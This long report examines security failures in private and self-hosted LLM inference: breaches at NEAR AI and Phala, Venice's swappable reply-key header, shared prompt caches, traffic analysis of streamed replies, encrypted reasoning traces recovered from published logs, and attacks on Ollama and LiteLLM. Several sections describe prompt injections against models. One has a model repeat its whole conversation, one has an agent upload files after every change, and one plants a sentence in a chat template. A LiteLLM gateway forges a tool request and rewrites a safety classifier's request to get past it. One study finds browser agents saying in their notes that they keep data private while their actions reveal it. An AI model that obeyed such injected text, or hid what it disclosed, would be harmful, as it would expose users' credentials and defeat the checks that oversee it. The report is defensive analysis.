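The attacker moved from the inference server into NEAR AI's other systems. From an internal system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already retired, the attacker downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some. The attacker also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that did not run in a TEE. Logs exposed two customers' keys to NEAR AI's service. The company found no sign that the attacker had opened stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

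On 8 November the attacker could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode, which is the more serious finding for customers who had paid for private inference. NEAR AI doesn't know, or hasn't said, whether the attacker watched any.

An agent resends its conversation at every step, so an attacker with one day's access could also read work from earlier days. Suppose the bank's coding agent started a task on 5 November, read a password that afternoon and finished on 8 November. If one of its last requests went through the affected server, the attacker could have read everything still in the conversation, including the password.

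NEAR AI contacted the users whose account details or agents it had confirmed were accessed, and said that anyone it hadn't contacted didn't need to do anything. The Hacker News notes that NEAR AI has not said whether it also contacted people whose requests had passed through the server. Those people may have lost the most. NEAR AI also hasn't said whether the server handled chats from Leo, the Brave browser's assistant, which uses a model called GLM 5.3 Flash in NEAR AI's TEE. The configuration file that Miller links to as evidence of the missing password is for the same model, but this doesn't show that the model ran on the breached server.

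A cautious customer would replace any credential that an agent sent to NEAR AI in those days, counting from 6 November because Miller dates the start of the attack two days earlier than the company does.

### A genuine attestation of vulnerable code

Attestation did not detect the attack because the server had loaded the software NEAR AI published. The attacker's code arrived later, in a request, so it did not change the fingerprint.

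NEAR AI acknowledges that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host, but not from a vulnerability in the software inside the protected environment. The company now promises to examine its inference software as strictly as the environment itself.

Once a host has fixed a flaw, customers need to remove the old version's fingerprint from their approved list as well as add the new one. Otherwise a dishonest employee could start a server with the vulnerable version, show clients its genuine attestation, and break in through the known flaw.

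### What network isolation would have changed

The server was evidently not cut off from the rest of NEAR AI, because the attacker got from it into other systems. To do that, the attacker must have either opened connections from the server or used credentials found on it. NEAR AI doesn't explain which, or whether the server could connect to the internet. The isolated containers that AWS offers for SageMaker can't make outbound connections and receive no AWS credentials, so an attacker in one of them would have found it much harder to reach other systems.

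| What the attacker obtained or could see | Would isolating the server have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| Account details of about 100 users | Very probably, because the attacker got to them from the server |
| Data from 18 older agents | Probably, if the attacker took the same path |
| Two customers' keys | Only if the logs that held them were on another machine |
| Requests in progress on the server | No, because the attacker's code was already running where the prompts were readable |

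An isolated server would also have made it harder to send prompts out, though the attacker could still have collected them in replies, as in the DeepSeek example. Private inference makes this harder to detect because the host normally can't read the replies and would see an encrypted answer of ordinary length going to an ordinary account.

A host can enforce network isolation outside the TEE or inside it. Customers can't see a firewall rule outside the TEE, and a dishonest host can remove it. Attestation covers a rule that is part of the software inside the TEE, but an attacker who gains full control of that software might switch the rule off. A careful host would therefore use both, so that the outer firewall still holds if an attacker takes over the TEE, and customers can detect it if an employee changes the inner rule.

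### A Phala server in bypass mode

The intruder at Phala took over a server that ran DeepSeek V4 Flash for OpenRouter's customers. Miller, who links to Phala's incident report, attributes this to two failures. The attacker got in through the company's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE, and the server was running in a developer bypass mode.

Programmers use modes like this to test software without all its protections, for example on a computer that lacks the right hardware. A bypass is harmless on a test machine with invented data, but on a server with real customers it removes the protection they bought private inference to get.

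Access to the dashboard alone should not have made the theft possible, because an attacker who controls a host's ordinary systems should find only encrypted text there. Miller therefore concludes that a TEE, properly used, should have stopped the theft. That seems right, but customers could reasonably expect a company that sells only private inference to use its TEEs properly.

Phala also had a warning. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported that the company's production traffic was passing through software left in a development bypass mode.

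A client could have noticed the bypass by asking for the server's attestation before sending anything. In the instructions Venice gives its customers, the client sends a random number and checks that it comes back in the signed evidence, that the evidence is valid, and that debug mode is off. If the server can't produce such evidence, or the evidence describes the wrong software, the client should stop. The client must also make sure it encrypts the prompt for the machine it has just checked. Where one protected machine passes prompts to another, the client's check must cover both, because the second could be bypassed even if the first is sound.

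The affected customers would have had difficulty doing any of this because they reached Phala through a gateway. An ordinary agent program that uses a gateway never contacts the server that runs the model, and it may have no information identifying Phala as the host. A customer who chose DeepSeek V4 Flash for its price also had no reason to look for an attestation. OpenRouter could have checked for all of them, but it didn't mention attestation among the remedies it listed in November.

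Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier breach that began outside the TEE. On 1 June, an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud interface to change protected virtual machines that belonged to other customers. Phala reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. Software outside a TEE often controls what runs inside it, so a flaw in that software can lead to the wrong program running even when the hardware is sound. Attestation can reveal the substitution, but only to clients that check the fingerprint every time they connect.

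Phala seems to have lost most of its business because of the November breach. According to Miller, OpenRouter sent Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day in the month up to 11 November, which was most of Phala's traffic, and nothing after that. At those rates, 0.8 to 1.4 trillion tokens went from OpenRouter to Phala during the 19 days of the intrusion. That is an upper limit on what the intruder could have read, because only some of the traffic was for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

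### The key for Venice's replies

Venice offers two levels of protection under similar names. What it calls a TEE model runs in protected hardware, but Venice receives the request in readable form first and can read everything that passes through it. With end-to-end encryption, the customer's client encrypts the prompt for the TEE, and Venice is supposed to relay only text it can't read.

At the second level, the client makes a pair of keys for the session. It uses the TEE's public key to encrypt the prompt, and it sends its own public key along so that the TEE can encrypt the reply. A public key isn't secret, so there is no harm in Venice seeing it. But the client sends it in a header, a line of information outside the encrypted part of the request, and a company that relays the request can change that line. KTibow, a security researcher who traces which hosts really serve the models that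 resellers offer, reported in November how someone at Venice could exploit this:

1. The bank's client sends an encrypted prompt, with the bank's public key in the header.
2. A dishonest employee at Venice, or an intruder on its servers, replaces the bank's key with another one.
3. The TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the reply with the key it received.
4. The thief decrypts the reply and reads it.

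The thief could then re-encrypt the reply with the bank's real key and send it on. The bank's client would decrypt it as usual, and the attestation would be genuine throughout. According to Miller, Venice's server already rewrites this header on every request, so a malicious change would not look out of place in the code.

A coding agent's replies contain the program it is writing and often quote the files it has read, so exposing the replies alone would be serious. KTibow argued that the prompts were at risk too, because Venice or Phala, which carry the traffic, could use a prompt injection to tell the model to repeat all previous content. The model would then put the conversation into a reply that the company could read. This is presumably possible because anybody can use the TEE's public key to encrypt an extra message.

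A thief in this position could also insert a tool request into the reply, as a malicious gateway can, unless the client also checks a signature from the TEE.

A researcher found this weakness and no theft is known, but it contradicted the promise that Venice could relay conversations without being able to read them. The fix is fairly simple in principle. The client can put its key inside the encrypted prompt, where Venice cannot see or change it, or it can agree on one session key with the TEE and use that in both directions. Other resellers may have the same problem, because NEAR AI designed the message format and Phala has kept it for older clients. Any reseller that relays such messages needs to check who could alter the header.

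### What the volunteers found and missed

Volunteers have done almost all the outside scrutiny of these systems. NEAR AI and Phala both build on dstack, open-source software for running programs in TEEs, and Venice's end-to-end encryption also depends on it. Miller knows of one professional audit of any of this software, zkSecurity's 2025 review of dstack. None of the private inference hosts Miller knows of has a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws in these systems, whereas Apple has one for Private Cloud Compute.

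The volunteers download a server's attestation and the source code it points to. They then look for anything the host could change without changing the attestation, such as a setting that decides which program runs or where the server can connect. This is a sensible way to catch a dishonest host, but it is less suited to catching an honest host's mistakes, because a stranger can get in through a route without a password even if the attested configuration fully discloses that route.

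The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, nevertheless came close to finding the flaws. It has reviewed every software image that NEAR AI has released since July, several dozen in all. In August it noted that SGLang's control routes needed no password, and in September that only NEAR AI's proxy kept outside requests from reaching them. Teemoon acknowledges that it missed both steps of the attack, which were the bug in the proxy and the route that could run code.

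This was still enough to justify action, because an engineer at NEAR AI who read the August review could have set a password without knowing how anyone might exploit the route. There was still no password when the attack came about three months later. Publishing a review does little good unless someone at the host is responsible for acting on it.

The record on Venice is worse. Four volunteer reviews since March looked at the code that handles the reply key, and all four missed the flaw. One was Miller's own, and two were by Juraj Bednar, who founded a hackerspace in Slovakia. If each reviewer had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the problem, the chance of all four missing it would be

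0.5⁴ ≈ 6 percent.

Either the flaw was much harder to see than that, or the reviewers shared an assumption, perhaps that a public key needs no protection. A customer shouldn't treat four people's reviews of a system as four separate assurances.

Openness can also help attackers. Anyone could read NEAR AI's configuration files and teemoon's notes, and the notes had described an unprotected route since August. There is no evidence that the attacker used them, but they would have been a very good starting point for someone looking for a way in.

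Even so, the case for publishing the code is stronger. The two mistakes at NEAR AI are public because outsiders could compare the company's report with its configuration files, and customers can now check whether the company has set a password. If NEAR AI had hidden the configuration, the password would still have been missing, and teemoon could not have reviewed the files. An attacker could still have found the route by sending requests to see which ones the server answered.

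These companies lack paid, systematic work on what is already public. A host could start by commissioning an audit of its proxy and serving code, offering rewards for reported flaws, and promising to answer each published finding by a set date. A bank choosing between private inference hosts can ask about all three before it signs a contract.

### Too few hosts for a breach rate

OpenRouter hasn't named the three hosts it removed after the Dragos study. Miller, citing a post on X, writes that they were "apparently" Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala. OpenRouter's traffic to Phala stopped after 11 November, which supports Phala's inclusion. If the list is right, one of the three sells only private inference, although all such hosts together handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day.

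It would be easy to conclude that protected hardware makes a host less safe. Miller cautions that private inference hosts are over-represented in a small sample, and the numbers are indeed too small for that conclusion. Traffic is also the wrong measure, because an intruder breaks into a company and not into a token. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gateway uses 60 hosts, that five of them offer only private inference, and that intruders get into three of the 60 at random. The chance that at least one of the three is a private inference host is

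1 − (55 × 54 × 53) ÷ (60 × 59 × 58) ≈ 23 percent.

So a result like OpenRouter's could occur by chance even if the hardware made no difference. Hosts also differ in how much they disclose. NEAR AI and Phala published reports on their breaches, while OpenRouter says some of the affected hosts have posted nothing publicly.

The breaches don't show that the hardware failed. The attacker at NEAR AI came in through software, and Phala had bypassed its own protection. But customers also rely on the rest of the service, including the proxy, the dashboard and the engineers who configure them, and nobody has measured how often those fail at hosts that use TEEs.

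## Leaks between customers and on the network: three experiments

The intruder at NEAR AI had to break into a server to read any prompts. Other researchers have learned things about strangers' prompts without a break-in, by timing a host's answers, measuring encrypted packets, or studying logs that customers had published.

### What a fast answer gives away

Prompt caching saves a host work only when a new prompt starts with exactly the same text as an earlier one. The first token of the reply then usually arrives sooner. If all customers share one cache, any of them can send some text, time the reply and learn whether somebody else has recently sent a prompt that starts the same way.

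Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial hosts for this in September and October 2024. They used separate accounts for the victim and the attacker. The victim's account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could plausibly have sent. The attacker's account then sent the same first 4,750 letters with a different ending, and the researchers timed the wait for the first token. For comparison, they also timed new random prompts that could not be in any cache. They collected 250 timings of each kind and reported caching only where chance would produce so large a difference less than once in 100 million tests.

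Eight hosts cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the researchers found the sharing in an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for search, but not in the chat model they tested. OpenAI's embedding model usually took 80 to 100 milliseconds to answer, but only about 35 when the text was in the cache. Anthropic shared a cache only within each customer's organisation, as its documentation stated.

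After Gu and colleagues told the hosts what they had found, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or documenting how their caches worked. OpenAI is the only host that Gu and colleagues name as having made a fix.

The researchers could not reconstruct a prompt they didn't already know. An attacker would have to guess it token by token and detect the tiny speedup from each correct guess, and a single mistake would invalidate every later guess. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, which makes it hard to repeat a measurement. The practical danger is that an attacker can confirm a guess. Suppose a competitor has a leaked draft of a long contract. If the host answers unusually fast when the competitor sends it, another customer has probably sent the same draft, though the timing doesn't show which customer.

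An agent's files are harder to check this way because the match has to begin at the first token, and an agent such as Codex puts the user's request and facts about the machine before any file it opens. The competitor would have to guess the request and those facts exactly too.

The simplest fix is a separate cache for each customer. Gu and colleagues expect this to lose little of the benefit of caching, because different customers rarely send long prompts that begin alike. That is less true of agents, since everyone who uses the same agent program sends much the same standing instructions. A host could instead share one cache among customers and delay the answers that it speeds up, which would save computation but give customers no extra speed. Even a cache shared only within a company can leak between departments, so a bank might want to register its mergers team as a separate organisation.

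### One account for all of a gateway's customers

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, ran a similar test on OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in November and December 2025. When customers connected directly, all three hosts kept each customer's cache separate, including Fireworks, which had shared its cache in 2024. But the sharing came back when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. OpenRouter normally uses its own account at each host, so the host treats all of OpenRouter's customers as one customer with one cache.

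| Host | Different customers, connecting directly | Different customers, through OpenRouter | Through OpenRouter, each with their own account at the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cache hits in 100 percent of tests | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Answers 42 milliseconds faster on average | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cache hits in 4.8 percent of tests | No sharing found |

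The percentages come from the hosts' responses, some of which include the number of tokens read from the cache. An attacker who can read that number doesn't need to time the responses.

The OpenAI result is the weakest, at about 12 of 250 requests, far below the half that Fahey required for a positive finding. But the prompts were random letters, so even a few matches are hard to explain unless customers were sharing a cache.

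OpenRouter's customers can avoid the problem by supplying their own key for each host, although this loses some of the convenience of a gateway. Fahey reported the findings to OpenRouter in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not reply after Fahey gave it access. The results are a year old and cover one model per host, but Fahey has published the code, so customers can run the test again.

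### Keeping customers apart inside the GPU

A separate cache protects customers only if the serving code keeps track of whose data is whose. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) broke this tracking by using a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to make it always return the stored results of the first request. When two test users, Alice and Bob, introduced themselves to the model at the same moment, both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

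Their system, GIFT, prevents this by keeping readable text away from the serving code. The customer's device turns the prompt into tokens and encrypts them with that customer's key. vLLM can still schedule requests and assign memory, because neither task requires reading the tokens. A separate program called the monitor decrypts the tokens just before they enter the GPU and records which customer owns each stretch of GPU memory. The monitor checks each operation before it runs and blocks any that would mix two customers' data. It encrypts the results with the owner's key before vLLM receives them.

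Tracking every number on the GPU would be far too slow, so Shi and colleagues worked out in advance how each of 29 families of GPU operations moves data. This lets the monitor run its checks on the CPU while the GPU is busy. On a server with eight GPUs, GIFT reduced throughput by at most 4.1 percent. A version that also keeps out the host, by running the monitor in a TEE, reduced throughput by up to 6.7 percent. The reduction rose to 10.7 percent with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up replies by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together.

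GIFT would be a good defence against the malicious serving code in the DeepSeek example, which copied the bank's access key into another customer's reply, because that code would hold only encrypted tokens. The monitor is also much easier to review than vLLM, since it has 5,600 lines of code and vLLM has 146,000. But people still have to write some of the monitor's rules by hand, and they can't do this reliably for GPU operations whose source code is unavailable. Shi and colleagues also didn't design GIFT to stop timing attacks, so a host that adopts it has to deal with those separately.

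### Guessing the topic of an encrypted conversation

Somebody who watches the network sees only encrypted traffic, but TLS doesn't hide how much text each packet contains:

size of encrypted data = size of text + a constant

Chat services usually stream a reply, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same café Wi-Fi can therefore record a long series of packet sizes and the intervals between packets for every reply.

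In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether this series reveals what a conversation is about. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the recorded traffic and tested them on 20 versions of the question that were not in the training data.

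The researchers scored each classifier on how many of the money-laundering conversations it found and how often its alarms were right, with 100 percent being perfect. The best classifier scored at least 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models leaked less, with scores between 71 and 84 percent.

A real observer would be looking for something much rarer, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one money-laundering conversation in 10,000. For those 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find a fifth of such conversations with no false alarms. This estimate is less secure than it sounds. When the classifiers had to find half of the conversations, the projected share of correct alarms fell for several models from 100 percent straight to 10.5 percent. A single false alarm would explain the drop if the test used a fifth of the unrelated questions,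 or about 2,340. One in 2,340 is 4.27 in 10,000, which gives

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5 percent.

So "no false alarms" probably means none in about 2,340 conversations, and an internet provider watching millions could still get many false alarms. The result is more convincing for the eight models where the classifier found half of the target conversations without a false alarm.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025. OpenAI and Microsoft add text of random length to each piece of a streamed reply. In a test on GPT-4o mini, this padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending tokens in groups of five and mixing in fake packets each had a similar effect on the same model, but the fake packets typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

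McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes the attack impractical with current methods, even though a score of 92.9 percent is still high. Their projections support this, since about 98 percent of alarms for an unpadded model with a similar score would be false if the observer tried to find a tenth of the target conversations. Other hosts declined to fix the problem or never replied, so customers need to ask whether theirs pads its replies. An unattended agent could also turn streaming off, since nobody is waiting to read the reply as it appears. The observer would then learn little more than the reply's total length.

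### What an agent's requests add

McDonald and Bar Or tested single questions and answers, not agents, but they expect longer conversations to leak more. An agent's requests could also be revealing. Each one contains the whole conversation so far, so

growth in request size ≈ model's last reply + new tool output.

The observer has already seen roughly how long the reply was and can subtract that to get the approximate size of the file the agent just opened. If the bank's agent is working on a public code project, a series of such sizes might identify the files it reads. This is inferred from the way agents resend text, not measured, and compression would make the estimate less accurate. The hosts' padding wouldn't prevent it, because they pad only replies. A TEE wouldn't either, because the observer measures the traffic before it reaches the TEE.

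Agents can also reveal private facts to the websites they use. *AgentTell* (2026) tested browser agents that had been told to keep something private, such as which subscription the user had. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the information, but in 784 of those its actions revealed it. One agent wrote that it was not sharing the user's plan with a new site, then opened that site's guide to the Plus plan. Encryption can't prevent this because the website is one end of the connection.

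### Hidden reasoning in published logs

Many models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide this reasoning or show only a summary, partly so that competitors can't train their own models on it. But the model may need its earlier reasoning at the next step, so the hosts return it to the customer in an encrypted block, which the agent program keeps and sends back with the next request. This saves the hosts from storing the reasoning themselves. According to TechTalks' *The silent data leak hidden inside encrypted reasoning traces*, it also helps them honour zero data retention.

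Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the encryption protected a block against changes but did not tie it to one account or conversation, or, in most cases, to one model. Anyone with a copy of a block could submit it from their own account and get a weaker model from the same host to repeat its contents.

The researchers collected 6,708 agent runs that people had published on GitHub and Hugging Face, and recovered the text of 315,320 blocks. An AI model flagged anything that looked sensitive, and a second check removed placeholders and other false positives. That left 1,028 blocks with at least one real sensitive item, from 328 runs (4.9 percent of those collected).

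| Distinct items recovered | All runs | Without benchmark runs | Of these, only in the hidden reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords, keys and access tokens | 182 | 126 | 16 |
| Personal information | 367 | 204 | 13 |
| File paths, internal addresses and other items | 392 | 374 | 35 |

The figures of 182 and 367 in the preprint's abstract include benchmark data, such as an invented person's passport and payment card. The 126 credentials from ordinary users' sessions are the better measure of harm. They consist of 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private keys.

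Most of these items were also in the visible part of the same log. Only 64, including 16 credentials, appeared solely in the encrypted blocks. (TechTalks mistakenly describes all 64 as credentials.) But a customer who had carefully cleaned the visible text would still have published everything in the blocks. Asking an agent to do the cleaning can make this worse, because the model may list the secrets in its hidden reasoning as it decides what to remove. In one published run, a model preparing a code repository for release listed live API keys in its hidden reasoning.

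A block can also carry a prompt injection. Panfilov and colleagues added such a block to a published run, and the reasoning in it called for uploading a file to an outside server. When Claude Opus 4.7 continued the run, it uploaded the file after every change. A person or program checking the visible text would not have found the instruction.

### Tying a block to its owner

The cryptographer Matthew Green had told the hosts in May 2026 that customers could reuse blocks outside their original conversation. Green says the hosts did not accept that this had security implications. They took the later report more seriously, and by August the researchers' methods no longer worked.

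Panfilov and colleagues propose a more thorough fix, in which the host adds a tag to each block. Leaving out some random values, it is

tag = H(customer ‖ conversation ‖ previous block),

where H is a hash function, as in attestation. The host would reject any block whose tag didn't match the account and conversation it came from. Checking the customer alone would stop strangers from using published blocks, and it would be easy to add. Checking the conversation is harder, because customers have good reasons to shorten a conversation, split it in two or switch to a cheaper model halfway through.

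Blocks created before such a change have no tag. The researchers recommend that hosts retire the old encryption keys, which would make those blocks permanently unreadable but also stop customers from resuming some paused work. Unless a host confirms that it has retired the keys, anyone who has published agent logs should assume that others can read the blocks and should replace any credentials the agent saw.

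Secrets aren't safe even in a tagged block. The model has to read the reasoning to use it, so an intruder with access to the customer's account might still get the model to repeat a secret it contains.

A host could avoid handing out blocks by storing the reasoning and giving the customer only a reference number. But it would then hold text that customers with zero data retention have asked it not to keep. Storing less at the host can therefore increase the amount of sensitive text in the customer's own logs. This is often still a good trade, because the customer controls those logs and the agent program usually keeps a transcript anyway. But the customer then has to protect the logs as carefully as it expects the host to protect its prompts.

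Those logs can hold many secrets even without hidden reasoning. *Soei* (2026) examined five months of one developer's agent logs and found strings resembling credentials in 16 of 45 sessions. The strings appeared in 1,326 records, only 44 of which were prompts the developer had written. The rest were the agent's messages and the commands it passed to its tools, so developers can't keep secrets out of the logs just by being careful about what they type. A filter that removed such strings before the logs were written to disk left none in the stored version. But a filter on the customer's side can't read encrypted blocks, so the customer has to delete those blocks entirely before sharing a log.

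## Running the model on one's own machines

A company that doesn't want to trust an inference host can download an open-weight model and run it on machines it controls. The company then doesn't have to worry about a host's staff reading its prompts or negotiate how long a host keeps them. A court can still demand any records the company keeps, but it has to demand them from the company.

The company also takes over the host's work of patching the serving code, deciding who may send requests, protecting the logs and blocking unwanted connections. Its administrators become the operators, and on an ordinary server they can read every prompt. AWS designed Mantle to prevent its staff from reading prompts, but few companies are likely to build anything similar.

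How much work this involves depends on where the machine is:

| Where the model runs | Outside company that could read prompts | Who maintains it |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop or workstation | None by design | Usually its user, who may never have run a server |
| Rented server | The cloud company, unless the model runs in a TEE | The customer, except for the hardware |
| Company data centre | None by design | The customer |
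| Installation with no outside connection | None by design | Whoever operates it, who has to bring in every update |

A model running in the customer's building isn't necessarily self-hosted. AWS, for example, will install Bedrock in a customer's data centre, but AWS still runs it. An agent with web or email tools can send data out wherever its model runs.

### A local model that a web page could reach

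NVIDIA's NemoClaw installs the AI agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It can also set up Ollama, a program for running open-weight models, so that prompts stay on the user's computer. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) showed that a single visit to a malicious web page could give an outsider control of that Ollama server.

Ollama doesn't require a password. Normally this is fairly safe because it accepts connections only at 127.0.0.1, an address that means "this computer". But NemoClaw isolated the agent in a sandbox, and programs inside it couldn't reach that address, so NemoClaw made Ollama accept connections from every network the computer was on. The installer still described Ollama as being on "localhost", which suggests that only the computer itself can reach it.

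Anyone on the same office or café network could then use the server directly. An attacker elsewhere could get in through the user's browser, with a technique called DNS rebinding:

1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain, and the browser loads it from the attacker's server.
2. The attacker changes the domain's numerical address to 127.0.0.1.
3. A script on the page sends another request to the same domain. The browser looks up the new address and delivers the request to Ollama on the user's own computer.

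Browsers normally stop one site's scripts from reading another site's data, but they tell sites apart by name, and the name hasn't changed.

NCC Group had already described the same attack on Ollama in 2024 and noted that the switch could take as little as three seconds. In response, Ollama began rejecting requests addressed to names that don't belong to the local machine. But it skips that check when it is set to accept connections from other networks, which NemoClaw had configured it to do.

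Itach and Luz then looked for a way to plant instructions that would last. Ollama can store standing instructions with a model, but OpenClaw sends its own, which replace the stored ones. So they changed the model's chat template, which Ollama uses to turn the agent's separate messages into one continuous text. Their version added a sentence to the agent's instructions every time:

text the model reads = agent's instructions + attacker's sentence + rest of the conversation

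The agent program doesn't receive this finished text, so it can't detect the addition. The model's name and size look the same, and the sentence stays in every later conversation until somebody restores the template. In the demonstration, the agent answered a prompt normally before the visit to the web page, but afterwards its answer to the same prompt contained a planted marker.

The sandbox would still have limited what the agent could do to the computer, but it would not have stopped the agent from misusing the code repositories and company accounts it had permission to use. Network isolation of the kind AWS offers on SageMaker would not have prevented the tampering either, because it blocks outgoing connections and these requests were incoming. To prevent it, Ollama needed to check who was sending the requests.

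NVIDIA published a security bulletin on 25 August and rated the flaw 8.1 out of 10. According to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026), the bulletin lists Linux versions up to 0.0.25 as affected but also associates the fix with version 0.0.25. In The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), however, Luz said that version 0.0.35 fixed the problem on macOS and Linux, and that NVIDIA had added only a warning on Windows. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists only "multiple versions", so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

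Checking which addresses Ollama accepts connections on is more reliable than going by the version number. On most systems, NemoClaw now keeps Ollama at 127.0.0.1, behind a proxy that requires a token. But in late August, NVIDIA's documentation still described Ollama as accepting connections from every network without a password when it ran directly on Windows.

The bulletin also understates the flaw's severity. It lists leaked information and loss of service but omits model tampering, and its rating assumes an attacker on a neighbouring network rather than one working through a web page. The Hacker News reported no known attacks as of 25 August.

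### Two and a half hours of malicious downloads

A company that uses several models often runs its own gateway so that it doesn't have to trust an outside one such as OpenRouter. LiteLLM is a common choice. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*, the security company Wiz found LiteLLM in roughly a third of the cloud environments it had data on.

The two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on the Python repository PyPI on 24 March 2026. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the project used when preparing releases. Attackers had compromised the scanner, which apparently gave them the credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name. Their code searched each machine for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets, then sent them to models.litellm.cloud, a domain unrelated to the project.

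LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says two hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, counting all versions, and 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would be

119,000 ÷ 40 ≈ 3,000 a minute.

Over 152 minutes, the rate is about 780 downloads a minute, just under half the normal total. This fits PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50 percent of installations take the newest version. The number of affected companies is smaller than the number of downloads because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

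Companies that used the project's official packaged gateway were unaffected, because it specifies an exact version of each component. PyPI also recommends waiting, for example, three days before installing any new release. That would have been more than enough here, but it can hold up an urgent security fix, so a company needs a way to make exceptions.

An outbound allow-list of exact names would have stopped the malicious code from sending anything to that domain. An administrator skimming a log might well have mistaken the domain for a genuine LiteLLM address.

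### What intruders took from a gateway

In August, Microsoft (2026) described a different kind of attack, in which intruders broke into a running LiteLLM gateway that was reachable from the internet. Microsoft thinks they probably combined two flaws, one that let them bypass the login and another that let them run commands.

The intruders first read the gateway's settings from memory, including its master key, its keys for model hosts and the password to its database. They copied the database's records of models and of the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed rival miners and left themselves a way to log in again.

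Microsoft found similar attacks on two other programs that companies run alongside their models. One was RAGFlow, which lets a model search a company's documents. The intruders altered it to send them each new host key that an administrator entered. If the company had replaced its keys before cleaning the server, the intruders would have received the replacements too.

A gateway is worth attacking even if every model behind it is isolated, because it handles prompts before they reach the models. Suppose the bank runs one model in a sealed container in its data centre, uses Claude through both Bedrock and Foundry, and sends all its requests through one LiteLLM gateway. An intruder in the gateway can read the prompts for all three and steal the keys for the two outside services without breaching the container.

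An intruder can also change the model's replies. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes a demonstration in which researchers took over a gateway that served Claude Code. When a developer typed only "hello", the gateway replaced the model's reply with a tool request. Claude Code ran it, which gave the researchers control of the developer's machine.

Claude Code was in a mode where a classifier, not the developer, approves each tool request. But the classifier's request went through the same gateway, and the researchers altered that request to make the action look permitted. A safety check offers little protection against someone who controls the connection it uses. The bank could send such checks directly to the host, or block dangerous commands on the developer's machine.

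The researchers had got in through three flaws that together let an ordinary user of the gateway become its administrator. They reported the flaws on 19 February, and the last fixes came out 65 days later, on 25 April. Anyone running LiteLLM then had to install the new version themselves.

Microsoft recommends that companies protect gateways as strictly as their most sensitive stores of secrets, keep management pages off the internet, and allow outbound connections only to approved hosts. An intruder could still send stolen prompts to an account at one of those hosts.

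Microsoft also advises giving each team its own key with a spending limit. This contains the damage if one team loses its key, but not if an intruder copies the whole database.

### Counting the servers left open

In February 2026, Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. Expert Insights reports that 294 of them, or 9.6 percent, accepted the software's default master key, including 191 that required no key at all. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers tried to exploit two LiteLLM flaws on decoy servers.

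The largest count of exposed model servers is in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with Censys, a company that scans the internet. It found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries through repeated scans over 293 days. Other counts are much lower. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 10,600 and sent each two harmless test prompts, which about 1,500 answered. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, by insecurestack, repeated a search by the security group Cisco Talos on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and got a far higher count than Talos had.

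| Count | Date | Method | Ollama servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | Shodan search | 1,139 |
| Censys | September 2025 | Censys's own scan data | 10,600 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Same Shodan search | Over 25,000 |
| SentinelLABS | Over 293 days | Repeated scans, counting every server seen at least once | 175,108 |

The figure of 175,108 is a running total, so it overstates how many servers were open on any one day. More than a third of them appeared only once, and a home computer whose internet address changed may have been counted several times. About 23,000 servers accounted for most of the sightings, and that number is a better estimate of how many stay open. The rise in the Shodan results is partly due to an improvement in Shodan itself, as insecurestack acknowledges.

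SentinelLABS is most concerned about the 48 percent of servers that advertise tool calling, which it describes as able to execute code. That probably overstates the danger, because advertising tool calling means only that the model can write a tool request. An agent program has to carry out the request, and a scan of the model server doesn't show whether one is connected.

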